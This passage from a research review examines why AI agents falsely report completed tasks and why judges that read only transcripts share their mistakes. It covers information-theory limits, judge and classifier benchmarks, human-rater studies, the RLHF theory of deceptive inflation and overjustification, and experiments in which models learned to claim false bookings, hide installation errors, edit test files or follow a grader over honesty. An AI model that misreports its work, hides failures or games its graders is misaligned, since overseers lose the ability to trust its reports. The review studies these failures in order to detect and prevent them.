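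*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) suggests that agents can change what they report even when the state of the task hasn't changed. When researchers withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployed models, though the step was still unfinished. This looks like overclaiming, but some agents may have understood "complete" to mean that their own part was over.

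Researchers could tell these explanations apart by pausing a task just before the final report, when the transcript already contains clear evidence of a failure. They could then copy the agent several times and change one thing in each copy. One copy would answer a neutral question about the facts, such as which files it hasn't read. Another would receive a plain list of the gaps before writing its report. A third would learn that someone will compare its report with the logs.

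| Explanation | Neutral question | List of the gaps | Warning about the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrong answer | Report improves | Little change, unless the agent rereads its history |
| Careless summary | Usually the right answer | Report improves | Improves if the agent rereads its history |
| Learned overclaiming | Right answer | Report often stays false | Report improves |

These predictions describe only tendencies. A neutral question might prompt an agent to search its history for the first time, so a right answer would show that it could work out the truth, but not that it had already done so. The warning is also ambiguous, because it could make a careless agent more careful or an overclaiming agent more candid. Researchers would therefore need to tell one more copy to reread the history, without mentioning the logs. Carelessness would be the more likely cause if rereading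 alone fixed the report, whereas overclaiming would be more likely if the report improved only when the agent expected someone to check it.

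## Why do raters who read only the transcript share the agent's mistake?

A rater is a person or language model that scores an agent's work. Raters who read only the transcript have the same evidence as the agent, so a misleading receipt can fool both. In the address example, the agent and the rater both read "Thank you" and conclude that the shop has changed the address.

The raters and the agent base their conclusions on the same web page, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the shop saved the change. Two people who read the same misprinted timetable would likewise agree on the wrong departure time. The agent's message, "Your address is updated", gives no further evidence to a rater who has seen the page, because the agent would have written it whether or not the shop had saved the change.

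### The information limit

The environment produces the transcript, and the rater works out a verdict from the transcript. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what any such chain can deliver:

I(E; V) ≤ I(E; T)

However capable a rater is, a verdict based only on the transcript can't, on average, reduce uncertainty about the environment more than the transcript itself does. Background knowledge, such as how often shops reject addresses, helps a rater interpret the transcript, but it doesn't reveal what happened to this particular address.

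Suppose the shop saves 95% of the addresses that customers submit. "Thank you" appears every time the shop saves one, and also for 40% of those it doesn't save. Given that page, the probability that the shop saved the address is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40) ≈ 98%

Out of 1,000 submissions, "Thank you" appears for 970, including 20 that the shop didn't save. When it appears, the agent and the rater should therefore both be 98% confident that the submission was saved, and neither has reasoned badly. Ten careful raters would approve the same 970 and be wrong about the same 20. A rater who counted the agent's "done" as a second piece of evidence, as strong as the page, would be 99.2% confident without having learned anything new.

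Suppose someone opens the account in each of those 970 cases, and that this check is 99% reliable whichever address is on file. On average, it will show the old address for 19.8 of the 20 unsaved submissions and, wrongly, for 9.5 of the 950 saved ones. When it shows the old address, the chance that the shop saved the new one falls from 98% to 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8), or 32%. A single check of the account can therefore provide evidence of a mistake that no number of extra readers could. But the check has to be independent. If the browser displays a stored copy of the account, the check may repeat the original error.

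We can measure the limit in the same example in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Uncertainty about each submission starts at 0.29 bits. Seeing which page appears removes 0.15 bits on average, so a verdict based only on the page cannot remove more than that.

This sets an upper limit on how well a rater can do, but it doesn't predict how close a rater will get. A careful rater can do better than the agent by noticing a clue that the agent overlooked. The agent's "done" can also be informative to a rater who sees only the final message, because the agent has seen things that the rater hasn't.

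### Approving every step of a failed task

Some raters score each action separately, asking whether it was sensible given everything before it. This doesn't escape the problem. Here is how such a rater might score the address task:

| Action | Evidence so far | Score | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the account page | The customer's request | Approve | Old address |
| Submit the form | The page shows the old address | Approve | Old address, change pending |
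| Book delivery to the registered address | "Thank you" | Approve | Old address, change rejected |
| Report success | "Thank you" and a booking confirmation | Approve | Old address |

All four approvals are defensible, but the parcel still goes to the wrong place. A strict rater might mark down the last step because the agent stated a likely outcome as fact, but the rater cannot tell from the transcript that the statement is false.

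Small doubts also add up over a long task. If "Thank you" appears after each of ten independent forms, the rater should be about 98% confident that the shop saved any given form, but only about 81% confident that it saved all ten.

A rater could instead refuse to approve the booking until the agent has reopened the account page. That rule would catch this failure, but it would also mark down many agents whose changes had gone through. Yang and colleagues' detector, which compares agents' reports with their transcripts, had a milder form of this problem. When an agent reported that installing some packages had created a particular file, the detector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted it because the file hadn't existed before and the installation had succeeded.

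People also tend to trust an answer when the steps behind it look sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge a web agent's answers. Some answers came with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and others with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

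### Judges that miss the clues

When a transcript can't reveal a mistake, raters miss it because they see the same evidence the agent saw. But many transcripts do contain signs of failure, such as the agent returning the wrong item or reporting a test it never ran, and raters often miss these too.

Advani tested five language models as judges on about 200 of the τ²-bench customer-service runs, roughly half false successes and half real ones. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence. Advani tried five prompts. One showed the full transcript, one left out the agent's closing message, and one left out everything the agent had said but kept its tool calls and their results. Of the other two, one told the judge to work through a checklist and the other told it to go turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's specification of the task,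 including the expected actions.

The scores in the table are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A judge that scores below 0.5 tends to find the real success more suspicious.

| Judge | Full transcript | No closing message | Checklist | Tools only | Turn by turn | With task specification |
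|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | – |

No score is above 0.65. With so few runs, chance could easily move a score by 0.04, so most of the differences between prompts mean little.

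The information limit can't explain these results, because the evidence was available and the judges didn't use it well. At the airline and the shop, only the agent can change the database, so its tool calls largely determine the final state. A judge with the list of expected actions could have compared it with the agent's tool calls, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 0.63 with that list.

Advani attributes this to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence of success. Part of the evidence is a comparison of false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admits that it couldn't do the task. The agent failed in both groups, so a good judge would suspect them equally, but the judges were much more suspicious of the honest failures, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30 for every combination of judge and prompt.

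Part of that gap is reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. But the gap also appeared when the judges couldn't see the closing message, so other parts of the transcript must matter too. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of success, while the tool calls stayed the same. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases, or about a quarter.

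Advani reports that the judges failed on AppWorld too, where the best score was 0.54. That result is hard to interpret because the AppWorld comparison contained only failed runs. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half, so a judge that correctly called every run a failure would also have scored about 0.5.

Judges can also adopt the mistakes in an agent's reasoning. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 judges with human experts on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge approved were failures according to the experts. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had applied it. The judge repeated this claim and approved the run. When another agent was told to buy cereal but only added it to the cart, the judge described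 this as a purchase.

Errors like these make an agent look more capable than it is. On WebArena, the set of website tasks, an agent running on Qwen2.5-VL had a success rate of 52.6% according to a GPT-4o judge, but 33.3% according to the experts.

The judges in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, but later work has found the same bias. *OSReward* (2026) collected 1,019 runs of computer-use agents, some of them 100 steps long, with verdicts from human annotators. Judges accepted false successes far more often than they rejected real ones.

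Newer models can find many of the clues if told where to look, as GPT-6 Astra did in the detector by Yang and colleagues. The gap between a good judge and a perfect one may therefore shrink, but even a perfect judge that read only the transcript would approve the address task.

### Detectors that recognise the pattern of failure

Much simpler classifiers outperformed Advani's judges. Advani trained the classifiers on labelled runs to recognise the words and word pairs that distinguish false successes from real ones. They reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that weren't in the training data. A small language model trained on the same labels did no better, at 0.83.

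A company could have staff review only the most suspicious runs. With 10% of runs flagged, a classifier caught 72% of false successes, and half of its flags were wrong. The best judge caught 13%. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, the classifier would flag 100 runs. About 50 of those would be false successes, and it would miss about 20 others.

The two figures come from different mixes of runs. The published results imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. On the classifier's mix, the judge would have caught roughly 15% of the false successes, so the large difference between the judge and the classifier would remain. But only about 10% of the judge's flags would have been correct, compared with 50% of the classifier's. In the published results, 58% of the judge's flags were correct.

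The classifiers do well without checking whether any reservation or refund exists. They have learned what false successes tend to look like, and the most useful clues included phrases such as "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". Refund tasks, for example, may fail more often than others, so mentioning a refund can be a warning sign even though many refunds go through. A classifier would give two identical transcripts the same score even if the refund existed in only one of the runs.

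Clues like these don't carry over well to other work. When Advani transferred classifiers between the airline and the shop, their AUROCs fell to 0.66–0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting brought the simplest classifier's AUROC back up to 0.79–0.83, but someone has to find out the true outcomes to label those examples.

The classifiers may have relearned the closing phrases that Advani used to label the runs, which would make their results circular. This doesn't seem to be the main explanation for their performance, because a classifier trained without the closing message scored 0.92, and one trained on the closing message alone scored 0.93. Both scores come from an easier test, in which the same tasks could appear in training and testing.

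Advani recommends the classifiers only for choosing which runs people should review, and suggests checking the environment directly when more is at stake.

### Reports, transcripts, screenshots and live state

What a rater can see determines which failures are detectable at all. In the address example, four kinds of evidence would show the following:

| What the rater sees | What it shows |
|---|---|
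| Final report | "Address updated, delivery booked" |
| Full transcript | "Thank you", with no later visit to the account page |
| Screenshots | The "Thank you" page itself |
| Live account | The old address |

Raters can see the failure only by looking at the live account. With the full transcript, they can at least see that nobody checked, but with only the final report, they can't tell whether the agent reopened the account.

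Final reports leave out most of what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. They also asked a model to reconstruct the types of action in each session, such as reading a file or running a command, from the report alone, and it recovered about a fifth of the log.

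Reports have to leave some things out, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. A short report would be fine if it included what a reader needed to spot trouble. But readers can't treat a lack of detail as a warning sign, because reports were almost as detailed when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code as when they didn't (the difference was 1.6 percentage points). When an agent departed from its stated plan, the sequence of events in its report tended to be closer to the plan than to what it had done.

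Some reports also included unsupported claims that a rater with the log could catch. One stated "All tests pass" when the agent had searched through the test files but never run them. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push command.

A model that can read the log may still miss unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether the logged actions supported each claim, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model accepted 67% of the 99 claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. The model was too lenient in 37 cases and too strict in seven, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its decisions.

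Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured more directly how much each kind of record preserves. They wrote 4,799 questions about what happened in 37 coding tasks, then had the same model answer them from different records. It answered 52.0% correctly from the agent's reports, 73.6% from everything displayed in the terminal, and 92.7% from the full record, which includes tool results and reasoning. In one task, the agent noticed that changing a password could cause a server error for a user logged in on another device. This risk appeared in the full record but not in the agent's reports.

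Even in 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug, the model answered 34.8 percentage points fewer questions correctly from the final reports than from the full record. When Xu and colleagues added brief mentions of missing facts to reports, the model's answers didn't improve, but adding the supporting details helped. The researchers took the correct answers from the record itself, so the 92.7% score measures knowledge of the transcript. If a tool had falsely reported a successful edit, the "correct" answer would be that the edit had succeeded.

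Even the full transcript contains only what the agent chose to look at. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors but filtered its output to lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed how many files the tool had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error. The filter would have kept any errors the tool listed out of the transcript, so a rater could have noticed the filter but not seen what it removed.

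Screenshots help raters when the agent misdescribes what is on the screen. In *AgentRewardBench*, an agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had chosen correctly. A judge without the screenshots believed the agent's claim.

On average, though, the benefit was small. Lù and colleagues found that a GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 60.7% with no view of the final page, 61.5% with a text description of the page's structure, and 64.5% with a screenshot. Giving it both lowered precision to 62.1%, perhaps because the extra material was distracting. A screenshot of the "Thank you" page also contains no more information about the account than the words on the page do.

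Reading the live state avoids that limit. In a small comparison in *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the applications' data matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a judge that read screenshots matched it on 95. But such programs can be too strict. One official check that Lù and colleagues examined required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

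The human verdicts in these comparisons aren't perfect either. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* worked mainly from screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, although they could open the environment when the screenshots weren't enough. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert reviewed 30 of the runs that the first experts had marked as successful and considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one whose picture was a phone screenshot. A judge that agrees with the first experts may therefore share some of their mistakes.

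### Experiments with human raters

The few experiments with human raters are small. In the two most relevant ones from 2026, people could also check the work themselves, so people with only a transcript might do worse.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the built-in checks didn't catch. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

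In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required check, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. But much of this extra work couldn't have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would still give the right answer. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero.

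The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check produced evidence of the defect | 34 |
| A check exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Most of these people were in the same position as a rater who trusts "Thank you". The built-in checks passed whether or not the code had a hidden defect, so a pass was no evidence that the defect was absent. One participant said of two sets of tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The agent had no better evidence, and when people asked it to check its own code, it often reassured them without a relevant test.

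Participants fixed more of the hidden defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, going from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted, not more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The rates also depended heavily on the defect, since participants fixed 75% of the billing errors but only 8% of the errors in the hardest task.

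Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record of a web agent's work to help people judge its answers. In their final study, 12 people judged answers using either the agent's ordinary log or a new display, which added highlights, links and a list of requirements with ticks beside those the agent had met. Accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log.

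Part of the reason may be that the researchers filled in the list from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a green tick. The display made the agent's account easier to read but added no independent evidence. Many people opened the websites and checked for themselves, which may have kept accuracy similar in the two groups.

People can easily rely on the log even when better evidence is available. In the group's first study, for example, a participant asked an agent to order food and read in the log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, although the cart in the browser held only two.

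## What do agents learn when they are trained on such ratings?

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If raters approve of a "Thank you" page whether or not the address changed, this training rewards both outcomes equally. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what a model learns from raters who see only part of what happened.

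### True and apparent returns

The return is the total reward for everything that happens during a task. Write s for the full sequence of environment states and G(s) for what that sequence is really worth to the rater. The rater sees only some observations O(s), such as a log, and forms a belief about which sequences could have produced them. The return as it looks to the rater is an average over those possibilities:

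G_obs(s) = Σ_{s′} B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here B is the probability that the rater assigns to sequence s′ after seeing the observations. Suppose a successful address change is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the rater is 98% confident of success after seeing "Thank you". Then G_obs is 0.98 in both cases.

Lang and colleagues define two errors:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

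The rater overestimates a failed address change by 0.98 and underestimates a successful one by 0.02.

Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if raters had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore favours whatever has the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, when it should favour the highest average G, written J. This can go wrong in two ways. Both definitions compare a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with a reference policy:

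- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better to the rater (higher J_obs) and increases the average overestimation error.
- **Overjustification:** the policy does worse in reality (lower J) and reduces the average underestimation error.

Overjustification means sacrificing something of real value to look good. The paper's example is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but no time is left to plan the next steps.

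Theorem 4.5 in the paper applies when each state always produces the same observation. In that case, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is actually best but looks worse to the rater.

The proof uses the fact that, for any sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G. On average, then, overestimation minus underestimation equals J_obs − J. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best than for the one that is best, because the former has a higher J_obs and a lower J. It must therefore have higher overestimation (deceptive inflation), lower underestimation (overjustification), or both.

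### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The rater sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a working copy of CUDA is worth 10 and a failed CUDA installation is worth −5. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure hidden this way is worth −5 − r, where r is how much the rater dislikes the hiding itself.

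A successful installation appears in the log either way. A hidden failure leaves a log that mentions the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, exactly as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Let h be the rater's belief that such a log conceals a failed installation. To the rater, the missing CUDA message is worth −h(5 + r) on average, while a visible failure is worth −5. Hiding errors therefore looks better than showing them when:

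h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, training favours hiding errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a log without error messages comes from a failed installation. If r is 5, the threshold falls to 50%. The installation's chance of success doesn't affect the threshold, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hides errors.

The table shows two cases with r = 1. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 50%. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time and h is 90%.

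| Choice after installing the drivers | First case: true return | First case: apparent return | Second case: true return | Second case: apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, it learns overjustification. It should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious rater would take the quiet log for a hidden failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the rater.

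In another example, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python library, leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the rater dislikes reading. When the installation has a 50% chance of success and the detailed log carries a penalty of 1, the result depends on how likely the rater thinks it is that no message means success. Above 30%, training favours skipping the installation and letting the rater assume it worked. Below 30%, it favours the detailed log. Training never favours the ordinary quiet installation, which is what the rater wants.

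Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents on these tasks. In the CUDA task, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicted. These runs used a formula as the rater and an environment with only seven states, so they confirm the mathematics but aren't evidence about real raters.

The problem would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved. Such a rater would know that this agent always hides errors, and would read a quiet log as a failure. Apparent and true returns would then be equal on average. Real raters are unlikely to manage this, partly because training keeps changing the agent.

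### Correcting for what raters can't see

A developer who knows that raters saw only the log could try to infer what the raters would have wanted with full information. Theorem 5.2 shows that this inference can fail even if the developer knows exactly what raters believe after every possible log.

The reason is that ratings depend on G only through its averages under the rater's beliefs. Any change to G that leaves all those averages the same also leaves the ratings the same. Write **B** for the table of beliefs and **Γ** for the operation that adds up rewards into returns. Two return functions produce identical ratings exactly when they differ by a constant plus a member of this set:

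ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

These are the return functions that some set of rewards could produce and that average to zero after every log. Lang and colleagues call this set of functions the ambiguity.

In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks the two cases are equally likely and values each at 10. The rater would give the same ratings if they valued success at 20 with suppression and 0 without it, because the average is still 10. A developer who inferred the second set of values would train the agent to hide errors, and no further ratings could reveal the mistake.

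The NumPy task has no such ambiguity. Across four test settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting were still ambiguous. Their method also needs a full description of the rater's beliefs, and they acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

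### When the agent is fooled too

The theory assumes that the agent sees the true state of the environment. An agent that trusts a misleading receipt doesn't know about the failure, so it can't decide to hide it. But it can decide whether to check for failures, and training on ratings can teach it not to check.

In the 20-step task described earlier, checking every step raised the chance of finishing without an uncaught failure from 0.67 to 0.96. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the extra time the checks take subtracts 0.05.

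- **Graded on the real outcome:** checking scores 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91, and skipping the checks scores 0.67.
- **Graded by a rater who sees success either way:** checking scores 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95, and skipping the checks scores 1.00.

The rater gives higher scores to the agent that fails a third of the time. That agent may believe its own reports, but skipping the checks counts as deceptive inflation because it makes the agent look better to the rater and raises the average overestimation from 0.04 to 0.33. The definition compares true and apparent returns, so what the agent knew doesn't matter.

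This result depends on the rater missing nearly every failure. If the rater notices a share d of failures, an agent that skips the checks scores 1 − 0.33d and one that runs them scores 0.95 − 0.04d. Checking therefore scores higher once d exceeds about 17%, so even a fairly poor rater could encourage it, provided that failures leave a trace in the transcript. If the checks lowered the score by 0.20 instead of 0.05, the rater would have to notice about 69% of failures.

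An agent has even less incentive to check when it can't repair the failures it finds. If an honest agent's checks are perfect but it can only report the failures, it would score 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62, while an agent that never checked would still score 1.00.

### Rewarding visible checks

Raters could give extra credit for checking, but they may not be able to tell a useful check from an empty one. In the address example, reopening the account page could reveal the old address, while rereading the "Thank you" page couldn't. If an empty check lowers the agent's score by only 0.01 and a rater adds 0.10 for any visible checking, the agent gains 0.09 by making an empty check.

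| Habit | Real outcome | Rater who sees success either way | Same rater with a bonus for checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Useful checks | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Empty checks | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

The bonus makes useful checks better than none, but it makes empty checks better still.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) designed the training method in *Lean4AgenticRL* with this risk in mind. They reward coding agents for completing each stage of a plan as well as for the final result, and a language model judges some of the stages. They warn that if a stage requires repeated attempts to fix a problem, an agent could run the same test command several times to satisfy the judge.

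Their defence is to run programs that detect patterns such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. These programs can only subtract reward, so an agent can't gain reward by gaming them. The method also caps the reward for each stage at half the reward for the final result. These precautions are sensible, but a pattern detector would probably miss an agent that reread the "Thank you" page once, because that looks like an ordinary check.

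### Training on feedback from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the theory on an agent that uses tools. In the experiment, Llama 3 8B helped simulated users book things such as flights. The booking tool returned an error that the model could see but the user couldn't. Another copy of Llama 3 8B played the user and gave feedback, which the researchers used for training over several rounds.

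Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. All three responses avoid admitting the failure, but only the first falsely claims success.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, which also avoided bad feedback and was harder to recognise.

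In these experiments, the model could see the error, so it learned to misreport what had happened rather than to be mistaken about it. This difference may be harder to see in a model that reasons before it answers. In a separate therapy-style task, the researchers asked trained models to write out their reasoning, which they hadn't done in training. The reasoning consistently justified the behaviour that training had rewarded, even when this meant misreading what the user had written. If the same thing happened in a booking task, the agent might convince itself that the booking had worked.

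The conversations were short and the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) as evidence that the effect also occurs with real people. That study found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

### Ratings after the consequences

If the problem is that raters judge too early, they could wait to see what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an easier version in which raters see simulated consequences.

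They trained small open models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see a table of product features, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, who had a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution. In one version of the training, the customer rated the assistant straight after deciding what to buy. In the other, the customer learned whether the product met the requirement before giving the rating.

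During training on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the true value of their purchases fell. One assistant trained this way said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained on later ratings correctly said that none of the options had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. They scored each person's choice as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

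| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two assistants almost the same ratings at first, so no one could have identified the better one from immediate ratings. Real people experienced the difference, although the raters used in training were simulated.

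The method works because an assistant can raise a customer's expectations by exaggerating, but it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even when the simulator is imperfect, as long as those outcomes don't depend on what the assistant said.

That condition is harder to meet for an agent that edits files or submits forms. The shopping simulation had a table of correct product features. A simulator that had only the address transcript would probably predict from "Thank you" that the parcel would arrive at the new address. The rater would then see a false consequence that supported the false report.

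### Learning what the grader wants

Training might also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is a more general tendency than skipping checks or hiding errors. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training.

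When a grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of each saved version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, and the leadership wanted tasks completed by any means.

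Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, in a task it couldn't complete without that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which a model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, developers and a fictional EU law. When the grader wasn't one of the options, their preferences changed much less.

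Flawed grading seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, changing its beliefs about the grader's preferred style shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. In both cases, the grader had been accepting work that only appeared finished, as a rater does when it relies on a misleading transcript.

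The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the researchers didn't compare graders that read transcripts with graders that check the real outcome. But the results suggest that an agent could learn to report only the failures it expects someone to find.

### Agents trained on transcript ratings

Developers already train agents on verdicts from models that read logs and screenshots. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary computer interfaces, describes several attempts to make those verdicts more reliable. ZeroGUI queries a judge model several times about each run and accepts the run only if every verdict is positive. WebRL trains its reward model on the agent's own runs, so that the agent can't easily drift towards behaviour the reward model wasn't trained on.

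Both methods can reduce the judge's own mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a misleading screenshot. The survey describes keeping judges reliable through long training as an open problem.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained on an assembly task using only the judgments of a model that viewed images of the work. This judge often marked the task complete too early. The agent's scores rose during training, but it never learned to do the task. The judge had misinterpreted the images, so a better one might have avoided this failure.

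Training on customer satisfaction could reward unfinished work too. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate customer-service agents, found that satisfaction carried almost no information about whether an agent had completed its task. One deliberately worsened transcript stopped partway through the task and scored zero for completion, but human raters gave it 4.6 out of 7, the highest score of any worsened version. The study didn't train agents on these ratings, but training on them would do little to reward finishing the task.

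None of these experiments tests what happens when a receipt fools both the agent and the rater. The booking model could see the error and the shopping assistant could see the product table, so the prediction that ratings would teach an agent to stop checking still rests on the calculation.

Researchers could test it by training two copies of the same agent on tasks with silent failures that a second look would reveal. A judge would score one copy from its transcripts, and a program would score the other from the actual files or accounts. On new tasks, the researchers would count how often each copy checked its work and how often its report contradicted what it had seen. If the copy scored by the judge checked less than the other but reported accurately on what it saw, it would have learned not to look. If it checked just as often but reported success after finding the old address, it would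 have learned to misreport. Repeating the experiment with checks that take more or less effort would show how much the effort of checking matters.

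## How can an agent keep its picture accurate while it works?

An agent whose picture is out of date needs to look at the environment again. An agent that has invented a result needs to compare its claim with what its tools returned, and one that has misread a reply needs a check that would give a different result if its reading were wrong. Developers can build all of these checks into the tools and the harness, though this usually adds steps and tokens, the small units of text for which developers are charged when they use a model.

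### Tools that report the new state

A tool can include the current state in every reply so that the agent doesn't have to track its own position. In their Aegis study, Song and colleagues changed the command that moves between folders so that its reply gave the new location and listed what was there. They also changed the medical records tool so that, when it returned only part of a patient's history, it gave the total number of records and how many the agent had received so far.

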